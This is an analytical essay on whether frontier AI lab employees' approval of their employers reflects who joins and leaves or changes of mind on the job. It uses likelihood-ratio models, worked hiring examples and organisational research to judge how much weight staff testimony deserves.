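# Why AI lab employees think well of their employers: selection or belief change

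## What AI lab employees say about their employers, and two explanations for it

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems in the world and are called frontier AI companies, or AI labs. Some of their employees say publicly that the technology could kill everyone, and also that they think well of their employer. There are two common explanations. One is that the people who took these jobs already thought well of the company. The other is that the job, through its pay and daily contact with colleagues, changed their minds. How much an outsider should learn from an employee's praise of a lab depends on which explanation is right.

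In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research into making AI systems do what their developers intend), replied on X to Jacob Coxon, a colleague who had resigned the day before and accused the company of acting irresponsibly. According to the CBS News report *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than any human, and was not clearly on track to manage it. He also wrote, "I believe Anthropic is trying its best". NDTV also quotes him calling the risk from present models low and saying that his worry was superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves.

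This is weaker than a defence of Anthropic's existence. A company can try its best and still leave the world worse off, for instance because its presence makes its rivals hurry.

### Four claims

Anyone who asks whether lab employees approve of their employers has to say what approval means, because people run at least four claims together:

- *The company is net positive.* The world is better in expectation because the company exists. "In expectation" means averaged over the ways things could turn out, with more weight on the likelier ones.
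- *My own job is net positive.* The world is better in expectation because I do this work here.
- *AI will go well.*
- *My company is better than its rivals.*

None of these claims implies any of the others. Someone can think that every frontier company does harm and that Anthropic does somewhat less than OpenAI. A safety researcher can agree and still be glad to work at Anthropic if she thinks the company would go ahead without her and take less care. And a person who expects AI to end badly can call her company net positive because she thinks a bad end would be even more likely without it.

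Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, took a position on all four. Carlsmith is a philosopher who left a grant-making organisation to help Anthropic write the specification for the character of its Claude models. He judged Anthropic net positive in expectation. He argued that frontier companies can do some useful things that outsiders cannot do as well, such as studying alarming behaviour in the newest models and publishing the results, and he thought Anthropic unusually likely to do them. In his view, this outweighed the company's part in speeding up the race. He felt worse about the current landscape when he imagined it without Anthropic. But he was less sure than he wanted to be, and he noted that the thought experiment has to include whatever Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

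He said the company's net effect was not decisive in judging his own job, because he knew people doing good safety work at institutions he considered much more likely to be harmful. He gave a double-digit probability that AI destroys the whole future of the human species, and he thought no company had an adequate plan. He also said he would feel less comfortable working at some of the company's rivals.

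Other employees make weaker claims. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in response to the same resignation that AI developers carry on despite the risk partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible companies. He said he is there because he hopes his research will lower the chance of extinction-level outcomes. He may well also think Anthropic is net positive, but he doesn't claim or imply that in the post. All three Anthropic employees sound like defenders of the company, but Hubinger defends its effort, Carlsmith defends its net effect, and Marks defends his own work there. The argument over selection and belief change is mostly about the net effect.

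### Selection or belief change

Selection occurs when people who already hold a belief are more likely than others to join or stay. Belief change is the difference between what a person believes after joining and what they would have believed without the job.

In a 2026 exchange on an online forum, a participant considering a job at Anthropic weighed the two explanations. The participant imagined that, after a year there, other people might find the participant's views surprisingly close to the company's, and named three possible causes: selection, because people who want to join an organisation tend to share its outlook already; discussion with colleagues; and pressure from a selfish desire to keep the income. The participant guessed that the first two would explain most of the similarity, and considered discussion broadly good but the influence of income bad. The participant granted that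 most people are probably susceptible to that influence, but saw their own record of independence and selflessness as some reason to expect to be an exception.

The reply raised two objections to this. The first was that people often believe they can resist groupthink and are often wrong. The second, more interesting objection was that discussion is not independent of the other two causes. If most employees joined because they already agreed, or came to agree because of the money, then newcomers hear opinions every day that were shaped by selection or money. Even someone indifferent to money could pick up views that money had shaped in other people. The reply added that lab staff hand more and more of their thinking to their own AI systems, so an opinion heard from a colleague may have come from a model.

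The objection seems right about the mechanism, but it does not show that discussion is worthless. Colleagues at a lab have seen unreleased models and know how managers behave when a safety test delays a product. A newcomer who changes their mind after hearing about such things may simply be learning. Discussion and income both fall under the belief-change explanation, and the reply shows how selection among existing staff can contribute to belief change in newcomers.

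The forum reply linked to *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, in which Bailey describes applying for several jobs, including one on a frontier company's safety team. He promised himself and several people close to him that if he took such a job, he would donate everything it paid him above the salary of a less lucrative one. He thought this precaution was unnecessary, but almost immediately the lab job appealed to him much less. He had no offer at the time, and he noticed the money's influence only after it was gone.

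Bailey's account is one man's introspection about a time before he had joined any lab, so it is not a case of belief change on the job. It describes a change in how much he wanted the position, which is different from a change in his opinion of the company. But it does weaken the common defence that employees rarely think about their financial stake. In the comments under Carlsmith's essay, an Anthropic employee who holds shares said that their value hardly ever came to mind when arguing internally for things that would cost the company money. Another commenter replied that failing to notice an influence is poor evidence of its absence, and Bailey's experience fits that reply. The employee did not claim to be unbiased, but described a stable high-status job, the social surroundings and the pleasure of being in the know as much stronger pressures than the share price. If that is right, a lab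 could change employees' minds even while paying modestly.

### How the labs pay their staff

Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 made many of its pay terms public. The evidence on ordinary salaries is thinner. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000, a second-hand figure from late 2025 that may or may not include shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* gives the 2025 salary of the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as $654,167, so the very large sums come from shares rather than salary.

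Staff receive equity as options or restricted stock units. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, and it becomes valuable if the market price rises above that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share. Both must vest before the employee owns the shares or the right to buy them. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, most of Anthropic's stock units require four years of service, and they also depended on the listing going ahead.

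Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, for example, received 14 million options in 2024 at $1.30 each, according to Financial Express. A quarter vested after one year, and the rest vest monthly over the following three years, at about 292,000 options a month. The shares closed their first day of trading at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At that price, Rao gains options worth about $28 million before tax for each month he stays, compared with a salary of $850,000 a year. Hardly anyone else at the company can have a grant of that size, but a researcher with a far smaller one faces the same kind of choice, because employees who leave ordinarily give up whatever has not vested.

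On 30 June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Of that amount, $50.1 billion had vested and about $48 billion had not. The filing does not disclose how the options are spread across the staff, so an average per employee would mean little.

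According to the same report, Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 by the end of September 2026, so at least four in five had been there less than two years. On a four-year vesting schedule, people who joined that recently still have more than half of their first grant left to vest. They have also had little time for the job to change their minds, so if they already agree with the company, that is some evidence for selection.

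Owners of vested shares also remain exposed to the share price, at least for a while. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10% of their holdings on the first trading day, and IBTimes UK adds that eligible holders may sell a further 35% once the company publishes its 2026 results.

Many at Anthropic intend to give much of this away. The seven founders have pledged 80% of their stakes to charity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. A commenter with inside knowledge wrote under Carlsmith's essay that the company matches relatively early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity, and later employees' donations at a lower rate. Such pledges weaken the suspicion of plain greed more than the suspicion of bias, since an employee who plans to fund good causes with her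 shares still wants their price to rise.

### When an employee's word is evidence

None of these sums shows that the staff are wrong, or that they don't mean what they say. The pay matters because of what it might do to their testimony. Testimony is a person's statement that something is so, which a listener may take as a reason to believe it. It is evidence for a claim if the person would be more likely to make the statement when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much more likely:

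likelihood ratio = probability of the statement if the claim is true ÷ probability of the statement if the claim is false

The listener updates by multiplying their prior odds for the claim by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, so the statement is no evidence either way.

Suppose a driver who has just moved house thinks the garage on the corner is as likely to be honest as not, which is odds of 1 to 1. A neighbour tells her that it is honest. If he would say so 80% of the time about an honest garage and 20% of the time about a crooked one, the ratio of those two figures is 4, so her odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Then she learns that he is the owner's brother and would have vouched for the garage 95% of the time either way. The ratio is now 1, and her odds return to 1 to 1. This is true even if the brother is sincere, because he would have been equally sincere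 about a crooked garage.

For an AI lab, we need to estimate how likely an employee is to call the company net positive if it is, and how likely if it is not. Employees have seen things that outsiders have not, which should make these two probabilities differ. Selection and belief change can each reduce the difference, though in different ways and not always by the same amount. A legislator deciding how far to rely on a company's internal controls needs at least a rough idea of how large the remaining difference is, and so does a journalist with a source inside.

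The explanation also matters to someone deciding whether to accept a job offer. If selection explains most of the agreement, someone who joins with doubts can expect to keep them, perhaps as one of a few who have them. If belief change explains it, their doubts are a poor guide to what they will think in two years. They might plan to leave if the company turns out to be harmful, but the job may alter the judgement that plan depends on. Carlsmith has roughly this kind of plan, and says he will leave if he concludes that working at Anthropic is a mistake. He also intends to stay in touch with people who see AI differently and to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or watch the shares lose value, though he does not claim that these precautions remove the risk.

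Both explanations assume that agreement is widespread among staff, which a few posts by people who chose to speak up cannot establish. Some public statements by staff suggest considerable unease. CBS News reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to pace automated AI development. Marks, who signed it, says that many staff desperately want to slow down. But a person can sign such a letter and still think their own employer is net positive, so the number of signatures is weak evidence either way.

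*Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80,000 Hours, 2026) summarises the motives that Sun, a journalist, found in off-the-record interviews with lab researchers. Some believe that the eventual benefits justify the harm along the way. Others think that somebody will build superintelligence regardless and that they can steer it best by being at the forefront. Some want a financial stake for themselves and their families before the disruption comes, which is a reason to take the job whatever they think of the company. Sun was not running a poll, so her interviews do not show how common each motive is. Surveys of AI researchers can show this only if they separate out lab employees and ask about the employer as well as the technology.

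## Joining, changing one's mind and leaving: three sources of agreement

Suppose four in five employees of an AI lab told a pollster that their company is net positive. Nobody could tell from that figure alone how so many came to agree. People who already liked the company may have been more eager to join it. Some of the doubters it hired may have changed their minds, and others may have left.

### Joining and leaving

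Selection covers three different things, because applicants, employers and employees all get to choose:

- *Self-selection* is selection by the applicants, who choose where to apply and which offers to accept.
- *Screening* is selection by the employer, who hires people partly for what they believe.
- *Selective exit* is selection after hiring: doubters leave more often than believers.

Here, a believer is someone who thinks the company does more good than harm, and a doubter is anyone else, including people who have never thought about it.

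Each kind of selection requires believers and doubters to apply, be hired or leave at different rates. If a high salary attracts both groups equally, it causes no self-selection on this belief. If a tenth of each group leaves each year, whether by resignation or dismissal, these departures don't change the share of believers. Screening can be unintentional. An interviewer who never asks about the company's effect on the world, but warms to candidates who are excited about its mission, will probably still hire more believers.

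### Changing one's mind

Belief change is the difference between what an employee thinks now and what she would have thought without the job. This is not the same as the change in her views since her first day. If reading the news would have improved her opinion of the employer anyway, the job did not change her mind. The job can also have affected an opinion that stayed the same, if that opinion would have changed had she worked elsewhere. Nobody can observe the same person both taking a job and turning it down, so researchers have to estimate what she would have thought without it from people who resemble her.

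A job can change someone's mind by giving her facts and arguments. A safety researcher might read the test results for an unreleased model, find the safeguards better than she had feared, and think more highly of the company. Pay can also affect what employees believe. An engineer with three years of unvested shares would lose them if he left, so he may be slow to conclude that the company does harm.

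Colleagues can change a newcomer's mind without offering any reasons, because she likes them, wants them to like her, and gets tired of being the one who objects. *ASA Theory* (Billsberry, 2004) describes a 1961 study by Newcomb at an American women's college with a strong liberal tradition, where many students from conservative backgrounds adopted liberal attitudes to win their classmates' acceptance.

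Deference differs from wanting to fit in. An accountant with no view of his own on whether the lab speeds up a dangerous race may accept the policy team's view because he knows they have thought about the question for years, and he would do so even if he disliked them.

These causes can be told apart by asking whether the belief would survive if one of them were removed. If the engineer would change his mind once his shares became worthless, his belief depended on his pay. If the accountant would change his mind on hearing that the policy team had changed theirs, he was deferring to them. A colleague's argument belongs under facts and arguments if it would have been just as convincing from a stranger. In practice the causes mix, since someone with a lot of shares may reread the reassuring arguments more often than the others.

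Staff who doubt but keep quiet are a separate case, because their beliefs have not changed. *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?* (Li and Van den Steen, 2019) is a theoretical paper on why people may enforce norms that go against their own beliefs. An organisation's norms can then differ from what its members think. According to the paper's analysis, such norms are more likely in attractive organisations, presumably because members have more to lose there. Many people badly want to work at an AI lab, so public agreement among its staff could well exceed private agreement.

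### A thousand hires

A made-up example shows how the sources of agreement add up. In a pool of qualified people, 30% think a certain company is net positive. The company hires 1,000 people from the pool, and 600 of them think so. Over the next few years, 100 of the 400 doubters change their minds. Then 50 of the original believers and 150 of the remaining doubters leave.

| Stage | Believers | Doubters | Share who believe | Added at this stage |
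|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pool, per 1,000 people | 300 | 700 | 30% | |
| On joining | 600 | 400 | 60% | 30 points |
| After the conversions | 700 | 300 | 70% | 10 points |
| After the departures | 650 | 150 | 81.25% | 11.25 points |

Of the 800 who remain, 650 agree. The gap between the staff and the pool is 51.25 points, of which 30 come from who joined, 10 from people changing their minds and 11.25 from who left. Attributing all 10 of the points from changed minds to the job assumes that none of the 100 converts would have come to agree without it. If 20 of them would have, the job changed only 80 minds, which is 8 points.

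The 30 points from entry can combine self-selection and screening. Suppose believers made up 45% of applicants, 50% of those who received offers, and 60% of those who accepted. Self-selection then accounts for 25 points (15 at application and 10 at acceptance) and screening for only 5. An outsider who sees only the pool and the new hires can't tell this company from one that turned doubters away on purpose.

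A researcher who surveyed only the 800 remaining employees, asking what they think now and what they thought on joining, would overstate the change in belief, even if everyone remembered perfectly and answered honestly. Of the 800, 550 believed from the start and 650 believe now, so agreement rose from 68.75% to 81.25%, or by 12.5 points. But only 100 of the 1,000 people hired converted, which is 10 points. The survey figure is higher because all the converts stayed while 200 others left, so the converts make up a larger share of those who remain. If converts had left at the same rate as everyone else, the two figures would match.

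The researcher would also overestimate selection at entry. She would see that 68.75% of the current staff believed when they joined, compared with 30% of the pool, and attribute the 38.75-point difference to hiring. With the 12.5 points she attributes to change, this would account for the whole 51.25-point gap. She would conclude that departures had contributed nothing, though one in five of the people hired had left and most of those who left were doubters.

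Even with complete records, the division between change and exit is partly a convention, because it depends on which we count first. If we remove the leavers before counting the conversions, exit contributes 8.75 points and change 12.5. The example counts the conversions first because they happened first, but at a real company people change their minds and leave throughout the same period.

The contribution of each source also depends on why the 50 original believers left. If they resigned because they had come to think the company harmful, then 100 people changed their minds in its favour and 50 against it. Belief change then contributed a net 5 points and exit contributed 16.25, while the final figure is still 81.25%. Later surveys of employees leave out staff who became disillusioned and resigned, so it can look as if people only ever change their minds in the company's favour.

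Doubters who hide their views would raise the reported figure further. If 50 of the 150 remaining doubters say they agree when their manager might see the answers, apparent agreement rises to 87.5%. The extra 6.25 points come from neither selection nor belief change, and a properly anonymous survey should remove most of them.

### Two theories of how organisations become uniform

Benjamin Schneider, an organisational psychologist, published his attraction-selection-attrition model in 1987. In the model, people apply to organisations that share their values, organisations hire applicants who resemble the existing staff, and people who turn out not to fit leave. These steps correspond to self-selection, screening and selective exit, though Schneider used "selection" only for the employer's choice. As the cycle repeats, the staff grow more alike. Schneider thought this was bad for the organisation.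 In *Do People Make the Place?*, Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1988) summarise his forecast as stagnation, then decline and eventually death, unless somebody counteracts the growing similarity.

There is decent evidence that organisations differ in the kinds of people they employ. *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998) compared the personalities of about 13,000 managers at 142 organisations in the United States. Personality varied by organisation as well as by industry. But the study measured the managers only once, so it cannot show whether managers at the same organisation were alike when they joined or became alike later.

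*Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?* (Oh, Han and colleagues, 2018) went further by following employees over time and estimating the effect of each step. The employees worked for a manufacturer, a bank and a pharmaceutical firm in South Korea, according to *Do Birds of a Feather Fly to Work Together?*, a summary from the Fox School of Business, part of the university where three of the researchers worked. Employers' hiring choices did most to make staff within a company alike, while applicants' choices of where to apply did most to make the companies different.

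The evidence on the separate steps is weaker. To study where people want to work, Bretz, Ash and Dreher measured fourteen psychological needs in students, then showed them staged job interviews at two imaginary organisations and had them choose between offers. One organisation rewarded individuals and the other rewarded collective effort. Only the need for achievement differed between the students who chose one and those who chose the other.

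Billsberry instead studied 621 real applicants to nine British utility companies. He compared their values with those of people seeking similar work elsewhere, and with those of the companies' employees and senior managers. The applicants' values matched the type of work, but once he allowed for this, they were not especially drawn to companies that shared their values. If AI researchers behave like his applicants, a lab will attract people who want to build large models, many of whom would have been equally happy at a rival. That would make staff more favourable to AI than the public is, but it would not explain as well why they prefer their own company.

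Studies of leaving have produced conflicting results. Billsberry reviews a study of 93 top management teams at American banks, in which executives were more likely to leave the more they differed from their team in characteristics such as age and education. He also reviews a study of 344 managers in four British organisations, where senior managers were no closer to the typical personality than junior ones. If misfits had been leaving along the way, the senior managers should have been closer. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* also tests whether departures make a workforce more alike, and its results do not support the idea.

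Most of this research concerns personality or general values, not opinions about the employer. A job is unlikely to make someone much more extraverted within a year, but it could easily change what she thinks of the company. Schneider's cycle works entirely by sorting people, so it doesn't account for such changes of opinion.

The economist Eric Van den Steen has a theory that includes both. *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010) uses a mathematical model to show how shared beliefs can arise, often unintentionally, through screening, self-sorting (much the same as self-selection) and joint learning that the manager directs. In an earlier working paper with the same title, he explains that people sort themselves because they want to work with others who share their beliefs, whom they expect to make the right decisions.

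Suppose a manager is 80% sure that releasing AI models early and learning from how people use them is safer than holding them back. An employee who agrees with her will release early when the decision is his, and she gives him an 80% chance of being right. She gives an employee who would hold the models back only a 20% chance. She therefore prefers to hire the one who agrees with her, even if she doesn't like him better or want flattery. An applicant can reason the same way about managers, and will look for one who shares his opinion.

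This reasoning works whether or not the manager's belief is true. It has little force if the manager is only 55% sure, since she then gives a candidate who agrees with her a 55% chance of being right and one who disagrees a 45% chance, or if the employee just follows instructions. Van den Steen accordingly finds that culture, in the sense of shared beliefs and values, is stronger where the manager has strong beliefs and employees make important decisions, and stronger among the more important employees. At an AI lab this would mean more agreement among research leaders than among accountants, so a survey that combines the two groups could miss the difference.

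After people join, joint learning brings their beliefs closer together. Colleagues see the same projects succeed and fail, and the manager has a large influence on which projects those are. This counts as belief change through facts, though the facts may be one-sided. For example, a lab that always releases early will have plenty of experience with early release and very little with holding back.

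Van den Steen also finds that older and more successful firms will have stronger shared beliefs, and that the apparent link between culture and performance may arise because performance affects culture. Staff at a successful lab might therefore agree with one another more than staff at a struggling one, even if the lab's success had nothing to do with whether it is good for the world. These are deductions from a model's assumptions, and nobody has tested them on AI labs.

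### How responsible people can staff an irresponsible company

In both theories, a company can end up with staff who are sincere and wrong. Kovarik (2025) applied this idea to AI risk in *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, a post on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on AI safety. Kovarik starts with a company that cares only about its finances, so the end of the world is no worse for it than bankruptcy. Kovarik argues that, on purely financial grounds, this company should accept a 10% chance of destroying the world, with no benefit if the world survives, rather than a certain loss of 20% of its market share.

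The employees would presumably rather lose the market share. But suppose the people the company could hire do not know that the risk is 10%, and five candidates estimate it at 2%, 5%, 10%, 15% and 18%. Their average estimate is 10%, which is correct. If the company hires only the two who sincerely consider the risk low enough to accept, the average estimate among its staff is 3.5%. Nobody has lied to these two or bribed them, but the company takes a risk that they would have refused had they known its size.

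Kovarik lists other mechanisms with the same result, but not all of them produce agreement. A company that hires people too shy to speak up ends up with employees who keep their doubts to themselves. So does one that fires dissenters, because each employee expects that objecting would get them fired and a more compliant replacement would do the work anyway. Kovarik advises against giving in to this reasoning, partly because replacing people is costly for the company. A company might also divide up information. If recognising a danger takes three facts and three separate teams each know one, most staff will never see the danger, and those who work it out may leave voluntarily.

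Kovarik offered the list to show that such a company is possible, not to describe accurately what drives real ones. A commenter who works at OpenAI guessed that selective hiring is "very real" there, but mostly described self-selection and selective exit, saying that many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join and that those who care a lot often become stressed and leave. The commenter doubted that OpenAI's division of information made much difference, and could think of only one person the company had arguably fired for acting on such worries, in complicated circumstances.

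The same commenter thought that most OpenAI staff don't regard extinction as a serious possibility and, like people in most jobs, have no strong beliefs about where their work is heading. The company had roughly doubled in size every year, and recruits from Google and Amazon brought their old employers' cultures with them. This makes strict screening seem unlikely, because a company that needs thousands of engineers quickly can't be very choosy about their opinions. The commenter also said that insisting on agreement makes hiring much harder. All of this is one employee's impression, but it suggests that any survey of staff should let people answer that they have no opinion.

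Kovarik's example also doesn't fit some labs well. The employees in the example accept the gamble because they think the risk is low, but Hubinger and Carlsmith both put the danger at 10% or more and work at Anthropic anyway. If selection explains their approval of the company, it must have worked through another belief, most likely that the world would be worse off if a rival took Anthropic's place. Another commenter on the post called this belief at least as central as anything on Kovarik's list. The commenter did not think it was obviously wrong, but worried that so many people at so many labs hold it about their own employer. They can't all be right unless each has an even worse company in mind.

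Kovarik acknowledged in the same discussion that a company that doesn't screen for beliefs could never disprove an accusation of hidden screening. A preference for certain beliefs might be hidden in a vague criterion such as "culture fit", and a critic who finds no bias in the obvious places can always suggest a less obvious one. Anyone who says that a lab screens for belief should therefore say what evidence would change their mind.

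### Hard cases

Jay Bailey lost interest in a job at Google DeepMind after pledging to give away the extra pay, and he took this as a sign that the money had been influencing him. One reader suggested that vividly imagining giving away a lot of money is unpleasant in itself, so the pledge may have made the job less attractive than it would have been at an ordinary salary. If so, the money attracted him less than his reaction suggests.

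An applicant's opinion of the company itself might improve when she hears what it pays. She would already be a believer on her first day, so a researcher surveying new hires would attribute her belief to selection. But she would not have held that belief without the prospect of the job, so it is a case of belief change, caused by pay, that happened before she joined. To classify her correctly, the researcher would have to know what she thought before she knew the job was a possibility. If 50 of the 600 believers in the worked example were like her, entry would account for 25 points instead of 30, and change for 15 instead of 10.

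*The person hired for being persuadable.* Some employers may prefer compliant people, as Kovarik suggests. Suppose a company hires a doubter because she seems easy to bring round, and within six months she agrees with everyone else. This is belief change rather than screening as defined above, because the company did not hire her for her belief, but its choice of people made such change more common. In the worked example, 100 of the 400 doubters (25%) converted. If only 10% of the doubters in the pool would have done so in the same jobs, 400 picked at random would have produced 40 converts. The 25% rate would then be a poor guide to a company that hires differently. The 10% rate also offers little reassurance to a doubter with a job offer, since the company picked her too.

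An applicant with friends at a lab may have shared their outlook before any of them worked there, because similar people tend to associate with one another. Sociologists call this tendency homophily. *Homophily in Social Networks* (McPherson et al., 2001) traces the research back to early studies of schoolchildren, who made friends more often with children of similar backgrounds. Or the applicant may have had no opinion about the lab and applied because she had heard so much about it. Billsberry argues that familiarity and exposure matter a great deal to where people apply. If familiarity and exposure attract believers and doubters alike, they don't select applicants by belief.

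An employee is harder to classify if friends at the company persuaded her to think well of it before she applied. She would hold that opinion even if she had never taken the job, so in her case this is self-selection. But if her friends formed their opinion by working there, the company changed her mind through them before it employed her. When staff have spent years persuading their friends, some people in the pool the company hires from also owe their good opinion to the company, so comparing staff with that pool will understate how many minds the company has changed.

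## What selection does to the value of staff testimony

Because of selection, an outsider should give little weight to the fact that most of a lab's staff think well of it. Selection doesn't change anyone's mind, so an engineer who thought well of the lab before she applied has the same reasons after she joins, and they are just as good. But this only partly justifies an outsider in giving her opinion the same weight as before she took the job.

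### When another believer adds no evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice who can't judge a question himself could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree about it. He pointed out that the obvious method, counting the other experts on each side, can fail badly. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a listener who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing his followers agree. Similarly, hearing a rumour from four people doesn't make it more credible if all four accepted it uncritically.

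He proved the point with likelihood ratios. Once the listener has taken the guru's belief into account, a follower's agreement multiplies the odds by

chance that the follower agrees if the guru is right ÷ chance that the follower agrees if the guru is wrong

A blind follower agrees 100% of the time whether her manager is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1. An analyst who adopts her manager's opinion 80% of the time also adds no evidence by agreeing, provided she is just as likely to adopt it when he is wrong. If she agreed 80% of the time when he was right and 50% of the time when he was wrong, her agreement would multiply the odds that he is right by 1.6.

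So she adds evidence only if she has some chance of catching his mistakes. Goldman says she could reach the belief without him, for example by running her own experiment, or she could listen to his reasons, think of objections he had never considered, and find that they fail. A small group of people who check beliefs in these ways can outweigh a much larger group that doesn't. Goldman would not advise a novice to believe creationists over evolutionary scientists even if there were more creationists.

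In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The size of a guru's following does seem to be some evidence that he is reliable, at least if his followers chose him over several others because his predictions kept coming true.

Goldman was mainly concerned with people who get their beliefs from one another. He comes closest to selection, which is a different problem, when he notes that a field that excludes certain viewpoints may fail to gather relevant evidence or to appreciate it. One of his examples may also involve selection, though he presents it as a conflict of interest. In a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those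 with drug-company sponsors. The companies' money may have slanted the conclusions, but the same gap could arise if companies mostly chose to sponsor studies of drugs they already had good reason to favour.

Lab employees could satisfy Goldman's condition perfectly, each having worked out her opinion alone, and their agreement could still be worth almost nothing.

### A hiring model

Suppose 60% of qualified people think a company is net positive when it is, 40% think so when it isn't, and each person decides independently. With these invented figures, qualified people have a modest ability to tell good companies from bad ones.

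If an outsider asks one of these people at random whether the company is net positive, a yes is evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5, and a no is equally strong evidence against it. An outsider who starts at even odds should then put the probability that the company is net positive at 60% after a yes and 40% after a no.

Now the company makes 1,000 offers to a cross-section of the same people. Believers accept 80% of the time and doubters 20%, so believers are four times as likely to join.

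| | If the company is net positive | If it is not | What one case is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believers who join | 480 | 320 | |
| Doubters who join | 80 | 120 | |
| Staff who agree | 85.7% | 72.7% | 1.18 to 1 in favour |
| Staff who disagree | 14.3% | 27.3% | 1.91 to 1 against |
| People who refuse the offer | 440 | 560 | 1.27 to 1 against |

When one employee agrees, the outsider now moves from 50% to only 54%. He would need to hear agreement from two or three employees to learn as much as he would from one person picked at random from the original pool. When an employee disagrees, he moves further than before, from 50% to 34%.

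Selection raises the value of a dissent by the same factor as it lowers the value of an assent, because the product of the two values doesn't change. That product always equals the odds of belief if the company is net positive divided by the odds of belief if it is not. In the pool, these odds are 3 to 2 and 2 to 3, so the first is 2.25 times the second. Fourfold selection multiplies both by four, giving 6 to 1 and 8 to 3, and the ratio is still 2.25. The values of an assent and a dissent are 1.5 and 1.5 in the pool, and 1.18 and 1.91 among the staff.

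Stricter selection makes assent weaker evidence and dissent stronger evidence. If believers were ten times as likely to join as nonbelievers, an assent would have a likelihood ratio of 1.08 to 1 in favor of the company doing good, and a dissent 2.09 to 1 against. As selection gets stricter still, the ratio for a dissent approaches 2.25 to 1 against, but dissenters become rarer. If the company hires only believers, the staff are unanimous whether or not it does any good, so their unanimity has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence either way.

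An individual believer's testimony keeps its full value as evidence if the outsider chose her before the company made any offers. Suppose he picked a friend from the pool, and she then got an offer and accepted it. Since 56% of people would accept if the company is net positive and 44% if it is not, her acceptance multiplies the odds that it is net positive by 1.27. If she then tells him that she thinks the company does good, that multiplies the odds by another 1.18. Together they multiply the odds by 1.5, exactly as her opinion would have if nobody had offered her a job. An outsider who first meets her at the company's office can't count her decision to join as evidence, because everyone he could have met there had joined and he did not see the refusals.

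The figure of 1.91 for a dissent applies to an employee picked at random, but the dissenters whom outsiders hear about are people who came forward. In the model, around 760 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees would be doubters if the company is net positive, and around 1,450 if it is not. Either way, it would hardly be surprising if one of them resigned and voiced their doubts in public. Jacob Coxon's public resignation is therefore weak evidence, though the reasons he gave might be strong evidence.

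A head count can still be informative if the outsider knows how strong the selection was. Suppose he surveys 100 employees at random and 86 agree. If he is sure that believers were four times as likely to join, the result is evidence of about 160 to 1 in the company's favour. But if believers were nine times as likely to join, a company that is not net positive would also have 85.7% agreement. An outsider who can't tell fourfold selection from ninefold may learn nothing from the survey. The 160 to 1 figure also depends on the employees having formed their opinions separately. If many took their view from the same few essays, Goldman's objection applies as well and the figure is far too high.

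### Whether joiners are too optimistic

In the hiring model, opinion is either yes or no, but people also differ in how much good they think a company does. Suppose each candidate estimates the company's net effect on a scale where zero means it makes no difference. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The errors are independent and average zero, so the candidates as a group are unbiased. A candidate joins only if her estimate is above 1.

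If the true value is 0, about 16% of the candidates join. Their average estimate is 1.53, and all of them overestimate the company by at least 1.

| True value | Share of candidates who join | Average estimate among joiners | Average overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2% | 1.37 | 2.37 |
| 0 | 16% | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 84% | 2.29 | 0.29 |

This is a problem for the claim that selection leaves the individual unaffected. Joining did not make anyone's reasoning worse, but people were more likely to join if their evidence happened to make the company look better than it was. Staff at worse companies are more misled. Those at a company with a true value of −1 sound almost as enthusiastic as those at a harmless one. The share of candidates who join varies far more, from 2% to 84% across the table.

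*Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) derives a closely related result for people choosing between actions. Someone who tries to pick the action most likely to succeed is more likely to pick one whose chances she overestimated than one whose chances she underestimated. The agents in the model are rational and disagree only because they start from different beliefs.

The same reasoning applies to choosing between labs. Suppose four labs are equally good, and an engineer joins whichever she rates highest, with the same random errors as before. On average she overestimates the lab she picks by about one standard deviation. If every engineer chooses this way, the staff of each lab will believe theirs is the best. A commenter on Kovarik's post worried that people at so many labs believe this about their own employer, but selection alone would produce this belief.

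This overoptimism might also make staff slower to discover their mistake. *Skill or Luck?*, an earlier working paper by Van den Steen (2002), showed that the same mechanism leads people to credit their successes to skill and blame their failures on bad luck more than an outsider would, and that this hinders learning. Staff who joined a lab because they overrated its safety work could take a good test result as proof that the approach works and a bad one as an accident.

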